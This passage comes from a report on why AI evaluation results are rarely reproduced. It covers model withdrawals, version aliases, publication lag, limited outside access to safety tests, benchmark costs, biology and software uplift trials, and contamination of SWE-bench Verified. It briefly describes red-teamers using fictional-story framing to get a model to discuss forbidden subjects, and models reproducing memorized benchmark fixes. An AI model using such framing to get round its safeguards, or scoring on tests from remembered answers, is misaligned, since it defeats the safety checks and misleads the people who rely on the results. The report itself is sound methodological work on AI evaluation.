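A different result on a new model would not refute the original finding, even if the test were rebuilt perfectly. Walters and Wilder measured what ChatGPT did in 2023. To show that they were wrong, somebody would have to find that the same system, given the same prompts, invented far fewer citations. Queen and Zou asked whether the result holds for a later model, which is a case of the last of the National Academies' four questions, whether a result holds in other situations. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) uses the term "claim currency" for how well a conclusion still holds after the models or tools have changed. An old result may remain the best evidence about the system that the researchers studied.

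Problems arise when authors generalize from the models they tested to language models as a whole. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 PLOS One article which concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The comparison may be reproducible for GPT-4o, but it is poor evidence about the models students were using when the article appeared.

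### Results that outsiders have not tried to reproduce

Everything above concerns published papers, public benchmarks or famous findings. The most important omission is developers' unpublished safety tests. Outsiders who have neither the questions nor the transcripts can't rerun these tests, so the failure rates don't include them.

Sometimes a company publishes the score and little else. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, said that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra gives "barely any details" about an internal test of how often the model makes things up, and omits the number of questions. OpenAI's announcement first put that rate at 4.2 percent, then at 2 percent, then at 4.2 again. The difference is 11 answers on a test of 500 questions but about one on a test of 50, so a reader who doesn't know the number of questions can't tell whether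 the change is meaningful. Third-party evaluations would help, but only eight of the 40 reports in *The novelty exposed* include one.

Failure rates from academic papers are not a reliable guide to these tests. A developer still has the model and usually the staff who ran the test, so it may be able to repeat its own work more easily than an outsider could reproduce a conference paper's results. But many of the conference papers also looked complete, and their missing scripts came to light only when someone else tried to run the code.

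## Why is reproduction so rarely attempted?

The main obstacle to reproducing an evaluation result depends on the kind of test. Outsiders can't rerun a developer's internal safety tests because they lack access, and more money wouldn't change that. For benchmarks that give agents long tasks, cost is a serious barrier. Many other benchmarks are public and cheap to run, so the most likely reason nobody reruns them is that nobody gains much by it. Every kind of attempt is also harder because developers withdraw old models, which limits the time for reproducing their results.

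### Withdrawn models

Sarkar finished testing on 11 June 2026, and on 15 July the hosting company withdrew four of the eight ranked models. In August, Sarkar found that six of the seven other models mentioned in the study were also gone.

The withdrawals also prevented anyone from confirming the cause of a mistake in an earlier version of the study, which had reported that models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible. The more likely cause of the failed connections was Sarkar's own software, which stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged a slow answer as a failed connection. By the time Sarkar suspected this, the host no longer offered the models.

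Because these were open models, another team could download the weights and run them on its own machines, which would be a close substitute for the original test despite different hardware and serving software. Outside teams can't do this with a closed model. Sarkar cites Johnson and Obradovich, who reported in 2024 that they could no longer resubmit the prompts from their own published study because OpenAI had withdrawn the model.

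Developers usually announce a withdrawal in advance. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI lists a model as "deprecated" once it announces an end date, and customers can use the model until that date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company gave three months' notice before withdrawing one version of GPT-4o in February 2026. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 will shut down on 11 December 2026, after customers have had it for 491 days, according to a schedule that users discuss in the forum thread *Clarification needed*.

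Access can also stop suddenly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, reported the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and listed the model as unavailable a week later. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* records that access returned on 1 July.

The developers retire models for ordinary business reasons. An OpenAI email, which a user posted as *Deprecation notice*, says the company wants to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. It also acknowledges that retiring them limits research.

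Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models, and endoflife.date, a site that tracks retirement dates, notes that the company may make past models available again. With the weights preserved, Anthropic could load a withdrawn model and repeat a disputed safety test, or let an outsider do so. Until it restores access, though, outsiders cannot repeat the test themselves. Even with the weights, a repeat test may not reproduce the old score, which also depended on the serving software and on any hidden instructions and filters around the model.

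### Names that change their meaning

The model behind a name can also change, because some names are aliases that the provider can point to a different model at any time. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" refers to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it on 7 October 2026. A team that ran the same code on 6 and 8 October would have tested two different models.

A dated name, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, should refer to one fixed version, which is why evaluators prefer it. In *Clarification needed*, a user asks which model the undated name gpt-5-mini will refer to once OpenAI has shut down the dated one. Many researchers don't record the dated name. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* examines a non-random sample of 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, and only seven identify the exact version of a model. A team trying to reproduce one of the other 33 could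 not be sure which version to request, even if the provider still offered them all.

Providers announce only some changes to their models. Sarkar points out that outsiders could not tell a silent update from ordinary variation between runs. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, call this the versioning problem. A provider could reduce it by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving researchers reason to trust that it does both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed provider that does all three.

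Even an exact version and date may not identify which model produced an answer. When a request to Claude Fable 5 triggers its safety filters, Anthropic can send the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found that this happened in about 8 percent of its benchmark tasks, mostly scientific questions. If Anthropic adjusts the filters, the share of answers from each model will change, and the score may change too, even though neither model has changed.

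### The lag between models and publications

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) measures how far research lags behind the models it studies. The sample contains 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compare language models with one another or with a standard such as human performance. For each publication, Gabashvili took the newest model tested and looked for a successor from the same developer. Of the 711 publications from 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97 percent appeared after the successor's release, compared with 69 percent in 2023.

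In 2026 the newest model in a typical publication was 531 days old. With the same delay, a study of GPT-5's August 2025 version would come out almost six weeks after OpenAI had shut the model down, too late for any reader to rerun the experiment.

Faster peer review would help only a little, because most of the delay comes before a journal receives the manuscript. The median model was 299 days old at that point, and publication took another 137 days. Gabashvili had the necessary dates for 538 journal articles, and about 92 percent of them appeared after the model's successor was released. If the journals had published every article on the day it arrived, the share would still have been 74 percent.

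These figures may understate the effect of peer review, because the 299 days include any time a manuscript spent at journals that rejected it. But even in preprints, which authors post without review, the models tested had a median age of 218 days. Researchers need time to adopt a model, run experiments and write up the results, and a second team has to spend much of that time again.

Once a model has a successor, fewer people care whether an earlier result was right, although Gabashvili stresses that the successor does not make that result wrong. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked the use of 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cite them. She defines a model's lifespan as the time during which researchers use it at least half as much as at its peak. This lifespan was 23 percent shorter with each later year of release. At that rate,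 a model released three years after another would have a lifespan less than half as long.

Part of this trend may come from the method. Trišović could estimate a lifespan only after a model's use had peaked, so recent models whose use is still growing are missing. But the trend persisted when the analysis excluded models observed for only a short time.

The original teams rarely return to their results either. Of the 40 studies in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, only three clearly reran part of the evaluation on a newer model.

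### Limits on outside access

Developers run many of their most important safety tests before release, when the public can't use the model. Some invite outside testers at this stage. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that these testers often get too little time, information and access to the model.

Testers can often only send the model text and read what comes back. They may not learn how the developer set up its own evaluations, or whether it used a specially trained version of the model, so they can't properly check the developer's results. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time would let testers debug and rerun their evaluations. Charnock and colleagues add that independent replication requires stable access, meaning outsiders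 can keep using the same version of a model after the developer replaces it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compiled the terms that companies offered outside testers in late 2025. Much of the information comes from the companies.

| Company | Longest continuous access before release | May testers publish their findings? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | not stated | yes, after company review and possible redaction |
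| OpenAI | 2 to 3 weeks | with approval for tests before release; freely for their own tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind | 3 to 5 weeks | not stated; company staff write the reports |
| xAI | more than 5 weeks | yes, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | not stated | yes, freely after release |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Where outsiders took part, they seem mostly to have run their own tests, which at best replicate the developer's findings. In the clearest example of a reproduction, outside groups gave summaries of their early findings to the developer, Anthropic, so that it could try to reproduce them.

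After release, anyone with an account can test the model, but not necessarily in the form the developer tested. Charnock and colleagues note that safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and that request limits may prevent testers from collecting enough data.

Michaelov and colleagues add that a closed model may be part of a hosted product with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools, so a researcher can't tell which part caused a result. The product may also return only text, without the probabilities the model gave to other possible answers. They conclude that tests of a closed model can support a claim that some system did something at least once. Such tests can support a claim about how well a particular model performs only if the provider solves the versioning problem, and a claim about why it performs that way requires even more information.

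Versioning is the most serious of these problems for a plain rerun. A second team can check whether a product scores 71 percent again without knowing why it got that score the first time. If the team gets 60 percent, however, it will struggle to explain the gap without knowing what else the product contains.

Developers have real reasons to restrict access. The probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens can reveal details of its size and design. A tester who can use a version without safeguards, or retrain the model, could misuse it or leak ways around its protections. Testers who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising testers also takes time from staff who may already be preparing a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure rooms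 for reading documents. They acknowledge that some technical tools for giving deeper access safely are still too slow or cumbersome to use widely.

### The cost of several runs

Cost can't explain why some simple tests are so rarely repeated. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests of everyday behaviour, such as how a model responds to disagreement, that cost a median of three cents per model.

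Agent benchmarks cost much more because an agent may query the model dozens of times for each task. One run is also seldom enough. With 198 questions, each team needed about 12 runs to show that two scores agree within 3 points. Under the same assumptions, each team would need about five runs for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Telling two similar agents apart can take far more runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the agents in their flight study would need roughly 39 to 113 runs each.

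The table shows what five runs would cost on several benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 prices for SWE-bench Verified and for a version whose bug reports include images. *CFAgentBench* (2026) has 40 tasks in construction finance. In PaperBench, agents must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and its cost comes from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The figure for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

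| Benchmark and model | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| CFAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.8 (estimate) | $11 | $57 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 | $760 | $3,800 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, Claude 5 | $2,270 | $11,350 |
| PaperBench, o1 | $9,500 | $47,500 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra (standard scaffold, maximum reasoning) | $26,100 | $130,500 |

The cost depends as much on the model as on the benchmark. *EarthVerse* (2026), which tests agents on problems about natural hazards, reports a cost of $3,272 for Claude Fable 5 and about $43 for the cheapest models. Checking several settings multiplies the cost. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning with two scaffolds, which cost about $359,000 in total.

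Long tasks take time as well as money. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, agents must rebuild entire programs without seeing the original code. Epoch AI runs each of 30 tasks three times and allows up to seven days per attempt. Under an earlier version of the rules, one attempt cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, almost a third of the notice period Anthropic guarantees before retiring a model.

Falling prices only partly reduce the cost of reproducing old results. *The Price of Progress* (2025) documents a decline in what users pay for a given level of performance. Much of the saving comes from switching to newer models, but a team reproducing an old result has to use the original model.

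Shortcuts reduce computation more for ordinary benchmarks than for agent benchmarks. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers have cut the computation for some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while nearly preserving the ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the best reductions are by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Shi and colleagues tried stopping an agent once its success or failure was predictable. This saved 13 to 26 percent of the steps but changed scores by one or two points on average, which is much of a 3-point margin.

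A well-funded laboratory can afford most of these sums, but many academic groups can't. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* notes that a single run of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. It argues that if only leading developers can afford reliable results on the hardest tests, AI evaluation will be concentrated in the companies that build AI.

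### Who would gain from a rerun?

A researcher who confirms a published score has done something useful but has little new to report, and by the time the paper appears, attention will probably have moved to the model's successor. A failed reproduction is more interesting, but researchers first have to show that the mistake isn't in their own setup, which can take longer than the rerun itself. These are reasons to expect few attempts at universities, even when the test is inexpensive to run.

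Rival developers have the money and expertise to rerun each other's tests, but they often copy the published scores instead. A company that reported a lower score for a competitor would have an interest in the result, so readers might not believe it unless a third party confirmed it.

Independent evaluators are more credible, but they depend on developers for early access. OpenAI makes the final decision about which of their findings appear in its documentation, and Google DeepMind pays outside testers for their time, according to the Future of Life Institute. These arrangements don't show that any tester has softened a result, but an organisation that hopes to test a developer's next model has a reason to avoid a public dispute about the current one. Charnock and colleagues see outside testers as a source of impartiality because they lack the developer's direct interest in the result. Outside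 testing is probably more impartial than testing by the developer alone.

Developers and evaluators also have reasons to keep the tests secret. Questions about making a biological weapon may be dangerous to publish, and any published question can end up in a model's training data. Because evaluators also want to keep their questions from developers, several companies agree not to store what outside testers send or what the model replies. This protects the test, but it means that only the evaluator has a record of the exchange.

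### Is it worth checking a model that will soon be replaced?

Reproducing a result is arguably wasted effort, since the model will probably be obsolete before anyone finishes checking it. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* makes the related point that fully rerunning a study after every model release would be expensive and often unnecessary, so researchers should do more when the stakes are higher. This is reasonable for many academic results. If a 2024 paper misjudged how well GPT-3.5 summarises code, correcting it now would help very few people.

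The argument is much weaker for the tests that developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release. A wrong result can lead a developer to release a dangerous model, or one with too few safeguards, and replacing the model a few months later does not undo the harm. GPT-5's first version will have been available for 16 months. If the model's weights are open, the developer can't withdraw it. The developer is also likely to use the same faulty test on the next model.

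Checking a safety result is most useful before a model's release, while the check can still affect the release decision. But outsiders have the least access then, and a developer that wants them to repeat its tests would have to give them the model earlier or delay the release.

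## Can evaluations with human participants be repeated?

Evaluations with human participants include uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people with a task; expert red-teaming; and rating studies, in which people score a model's output. A second team can copy a test's instructions but not its participants, and how much that matters depends on the kind of test.

### How an uplift study works

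*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift study in a physical biology laboratory, which tested whether chatbots help beginners with practical work that someone could misuse.

The 153 participants were adults recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the techniques involved. All of them received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models.

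An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with the internet and AI, and 76 to a control group with the internet only. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in talent and motivation, so any difference at the end comes from either the AI or chance. The assignment used random numbers from a public source, drawn at times the researchers had registered beforehand, so an outsider can audit it.

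For eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on the same five laboratory tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers blocked all the AI tools they knew of on the control group's devices. The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks. The staff who measured the samples did not know which group each sample came from, but the participants knew whether they had AI.

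Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five in the control group (6.6 percent). The estimated effect is the ratio of the two rates, 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting a beginner's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is this wide because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. By the usual formula, a second team would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent. That is about four times as many people as took part in the first trial, each working in a laboratory for eight weeks. A replication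 of the original size would probably be inconclusive too, and it would be a mistake to count it as evidence for or against the first trial's result.

Other analyses of the same trial suggest a modest benefit. The AI group generally got further through the steps of each task, and a statistical model that pools the tasks estimates a benefit of about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues turned to the pooled analysis because so few people had finished the tasks. A second team could register the pooled analysis in advance as its main analysis, which would make it a much better test.

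### What a second team can hold fixed

| Part of the biology trial | Can a second team use the same one? |
|---|---|
| Protocol and success criteria | Yes, if the record includes every amendment. Hong and colleagues lowered one threshold after the trial but before they knew who had been in which group |
| Analysis code | Yes, if the original team shares it |
| Measurements and chat logs, without names | Yes, if the original team shares them |
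| AI models | Only while the companies still offer them. Participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through |
| Participants | No. The original ones have learned the tasks |
| The public's experience with AI | No |

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the lower half of this table. (RCTs are randomised controlled trials, the design Hong and colleagues used.) The interviews, held in July and August 2025, covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. Reviewers sometimes ask researchers to try another model, and one interviewee explained why that is rarely realistic: "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run." Each new model requires new participants.

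New participants will have more experience with AI than the original ones had, and recruitment can't correct this difference, because the public has kept using AI and today's beginners in biology have used it for longer than the beginners of 2025 had. This experience could change the results. An interviewee at an AI company expected complete novices to gain little from AI at first, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Training everyone before the trial narrows the gap, but a four-hour course isn't equivalent to a year of daily use.

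It is also hard to keep the control group from using AI, because almost anyone can open a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, monitoring what they use, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people admit to cheating. Hong and colleagues did lend restricted devices, and four of the 76 people in their control group still reported occasional help from AI. Leaving those four out did not change the conclusions. Search engines now show AI-written answers too, so experimenters have to remove them, which makes the control group less like people working normally.

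The model can also change during a trial. One interviewee preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that the same model had started to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. An update that reaches only some participants can spoil the comparison between groups, but if it reaches everyone in the AI group, the comparison remains fair and measures the effect of a changing product. Hong and colleagues accepted a changing product because they wanted participants to have the best models available. Nobody can now recreate the sequence of models those participants used that summer.

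Records can partly make up for not being able to bring the same participants back. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), reproducibility for closed models depends on logs, prompts and metadata, since outsiders don't have the weights. Logs show what each person asked, which model answered and when. In the biology trial, they showed that 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, notes that participants may not realise they can show a chatbot pictures of their experiments. If a second team trained its participants to do this and found a larger benefit, it could only guess at the reason without the original logs.

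### METR's trials of software developers

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has tried to follow up its uplift study. The original trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They chose 246 tasks from their to-do lists, most of which would take an hour or two. METR randomised the tasks instead of the people, so chance decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Every developer therefore worked both with and without AI, which removes differences in skill between people from the comparison.

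The outcome was the time each task took. Developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they and outside experts had expected it to save time.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer AI tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported the results:

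| Trial | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. The study randomly assigned about half of their tasks to be done without it, and more developers than before refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Some developers also failed to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

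Missing and unfinished tasks did undermine the comparison, but in a predictable direction. The draw still decided when developers could use AI on the tasks they submitted and finished. But the tasks they didn't submit were probably those on which AI helped most, so the trial understates the time AI saves across all of a developer's work. Unfinished tasks are a bigger problem because developers abandoned them after the draw. If developers gave up on the longest tasks when they couldn't use AI, the remaining tasks without AI would look quicker than they should, which would also hide a speed-up.

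The reluctance is a poor explanation for the change from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up, since it should have pushed the result the other way. Chance is also a weak explanation. It would produce a difference this large only about once in 40 comparisons, based on a rough calculation that treats the original result and the returning developers' result as independent. Better tools and more practice with them are more likely causes, and METR also believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026.

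The size of the speed-up is harder to establish. METR had cut the hourly pay by two thirds, which probably made more people unwilling to work without AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was running, so their recorded times may be too long or too short. METR thinks the missing data affect only a minority of developers and tasks, but that minority is likely to include the heaviest users of AI, who may be the most interesting to study.

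The second trial neither confirms nor refutes the first. The original claim was that the tools of early 2025 slowed these developers down, and by August the tools, the tasks, the pay and most of the participants were different. METR has released the data from both trials, so outsiders can reanalyse the results. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how widely the results of repeated trials could differ if the true effect varied as much as it does in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, 95 percent of results would fall between a 55 percent reduction in time and a 193 percent increase. The width of the range depends heavily on the assumption, but the estimate is still a good reason not to treat a result with the opposite sign as a refutation.

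### Trials that are easier to repeat

METR's list of alternatives included shorter experiments with higher pay and giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned every participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

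No participant in this design has to work without AI, and a second team can set exactly the same task. But the design measures only the difference between two models on one task. It can be repeated only while both models remain available, a limit that would not apply to a control group without AI. And if METR publishes good solutions to the task, later models may learn them in training.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes testing people on the same set of tasks with each new model. It estimates that 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 per model. It would avoid the expense of a control group by comparing the results with estimates of how long the tasks take without AI. The same estimates can easily be reused for every model, but they may be wrong. In METR's first trial, even experienced developers misjudged how AI affected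 the time their own tasks took.

Surveys have the same weakness. In a survey METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is that large. A second survey could get the same figure only because its respondents overestimate the effect too.

### When biology studies seem to disagree

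*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI can let people with limited training perform at or above expert level on biology tasks done at a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists that study as having 57 novices, who were 4.16 times as accurate with AI. In a study of 153 novices, Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in the main outcome.

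Neither study is a failed replication of the other, because participants in one solved problems on a screen, while those in the other had to do physical work in a laboratory. Both groups in the laboratory study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing estimates from such different settings. It recommends measuring separately how AI affects finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. Separate measurements would also make replication more practical, because a second team could check the result for planning without renting a laboratory for eight weeks.

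Developers also run uplift studies, but they usually publish less detail about them. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether a pre-launch version of its model Beam helped people without a science background more than Kimi K3 did. Participants wrote plans for misusing a dangerous virus, and an expert scored them. Because of the small sample and a large outlier, Reflection says it can conclude only that neither model gives novices material help. Even this conclusion is stronger than such a trial would normally support, because a small sample can easily miss a real benefit. If the outlier was a participant who did unusually well, that result may be the most important one in the study.

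*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) states that only Anthropic currently runs trials with experts for biological risk, that these trials follow no standard design, and that outsiders can't replicate them.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from a pilot with volunteers that significance tests make no sense for uplift studies, and favors detailed descriptions of how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions probably do explain more about why people succeed or fail, and the biology trial's inconclusive result adds to their appeal. But a description alone gives a second team little that it could clearly confirm or contradict. The argument also assumes that nobody currently needs a yes-or-no answer from these studies, yet Reflection used its trial as one input when it assessed the risk of releasing Beam, a decision for which the size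 of the effect matters.

### Asking people to rate a model's answers

Rating studies should be easier to repeat because the model's answers are saved as text. A second team can show the same answers to new raters, even if the model no longer exists.

In the early 2020s, Anya Belz and other language technology researchers organised attempts to repeat published rating studies. Poor records were a major obstacle. *From Guidelines to Practice* (Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 5 percent of human evaluations could be repeated from public information alone. The rest lacked details such as the instructions to raters or the exact procedure. It also cites labelling projects that were repeated with new people, whose labels differed enough to affect the performance of models trained on them. Complex judgments are especially hard to repeat. Raters are more likely to agree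 on whether a sentence is grammatical than on whether an argument is persuasive.

A new panel may be harsher than the original and still prefer the same model, so a second team should compare how the panels rank the models as well as their average ratings. The guidelines for randomised trials also recommend hiding which condition produced each answer, shuffling the answers, measuring how well raters agree and checking whether they become stricter or more lenient over time. Agreement within a panel gives some idea of how much a new panel might differ. It is less informative if all the raters come from the same background, since they may agree for reasons that other people don't share.

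### Why two red teams find different failures

In expert red-teaming, even the questions differ from one tester to the next. A tester who finds that a model will discuss a forbidden subject in a fictional story will probably spend the next hour on stories, while one whose first few stories fail may switch to computer code. A virologist can spot a dangerous answer about viruses that a security engineer would overlook, and the reverse is true for malware. Two testers who type the same request can also end up following different leads, because the model's answers vary by chance.

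Two teams that find different failures don't contradict each other. If the second team has the first team's transcripts, it can check each failure by sending the same messages to the same model 50 times and counting how often the failure recurs. This turns one discovery into a small benchmark, with a rate that others can reproduce as long as the model is available. A rate of zero out of 50 suggests that the failure is rare or that something has changed, but the transcript remains evidence that it happened once.

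The overlap between the lists also helps estimate how many failures neither team found. Suppose one team finds 20 distinct failures, another finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's failures. If it also found half of all the failures that exist, there are about 60, of which the two teams have found 40. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. Here the estimate would usually be too low, because some failures are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. Even so, two long lists with almost nothing in common would be a strong sign that many failures remain undiscovered.

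A second team can refute a claim that a model has no serious failures by finding one, but it can never confirm the claim. Two unsuccessful searches show at most that people with certain skills, tools and time found nothing. Readers need to know all three to compare such searches.

Red-teaming can also be run as a controlled experiment. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports a trial with 527 red teams in three randomly assigned conditions, in which 67 experts scored the results without knowing which condition each came from. Overall, the uplift was below the study's threshold for concern. A new group of red teams could replicate that result because it doesn't depend on a particular team finding a particular failure. However, teams that all have to work on set problems are less likely to discover a danger that nobody had thought of.

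### The analysis, the claim and the original event

In a trial with people, only the analysis can be fully repeated with the "same data, code and conditions". If the original team shares anonymous data and working code, outsiders can recalculate the result and then check whether it holds under other reasonable analysis choices, such as excluding people who missed sessions. The guidelines call the first check reproducibility and the second robustness. They cite a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74 percent of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34 percent closely matched its numbers.

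Testing the claim itself requires new participants. In the same sciences, according to the guidelines, only about half of published claims replicate with new data, and the new effects are typically less than half the size of the originals. Uplift studies may replicate better or worse than this. The guidelines also note that reproducibility, robustness and replicability are almost uncorrelated, so a successful recalculation is little evidence of what new participants would do. A claim is easier to replicate if it specifies the kind of person, the kind of task and the particular model.

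Nobody can reproduce or replicate the original event, which in the biology trial was the effect of mid-2025 models on people with mid-2025 experience of AI. The only direct evidence of it is what the researchers recorded at the time, and outsiders may not be able to see those records. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were not expected to be published because of commercial or security concerns.

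## Which other evaluations can be run only once, and what can one run prove?

Some evaluations that don't involve people are also hard to run again. Models may already know the answers to a published test, the owner of a test may keep it secret, and some tests depend on events that happen only once. Testers can't be blamed for not repeating a test when a repeat would be impossible or uninformative. But the owner of a test that is only closed to outsiders has no such excuse, because they can still run it again.

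| What blocks a repeat | Example | Is a repeat impossible, pointless or closed to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Models have learned the answers in training | SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks | Pointless as a test of new models |
| The organisers publish the answers | First Proof, sets of research problems in mathematics | Pointless for new models after publication; possible before |
| The owner keeps the questions secret | FrontierMath | Closed to outsiders |
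| The results are dangerous | Unpublished weaknesses in encryption | Closed to outsiders |
| The outcome becomes known | Forecasting questions | Mostly pointless after the event; possible before |
| The participants and their questions change | Live votes by users | Impossible, though new people can judge saved answers |
| The situation will not recur | Observation of a deployed model | Impossible, though testers can rebuild single incidents |

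### Questions that models have already seen

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the tasks come from public software projects, which many AI developers use as training data. The fixes people wrote for these tasks were therefore online before the benchmark existed.

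To test what models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task, varying its approach over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not explicitly request, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes.

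Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, so remembered answers could add as much to a score as half a year of apparent progress, although OpenAI did not show that they did.

A second team can still rerun the benchmark to check a published score, but a high score no longer shows that a new model can fix unfamiliar bugs.

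OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It later reported that leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, after an audit found about 30 percent of the public tasks broken. OpenAI did not publish the audit's verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores with the broken tasks excluded.

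### Problems that can be used once

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, avoids contamination by using each set of problems only once. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved in their own research but not published. AI systems attempt the problems, and then the organisers release the solutions. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *First Proof* that the first ten questions, from February 2026, "cannot be reused in the future".

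Anyone could attempt the first set of problems by any method. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test for the second set. The organisers ran four systems themselves, with one attempt per problem, a limit of 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The organisers published the code, logs and referee reports.

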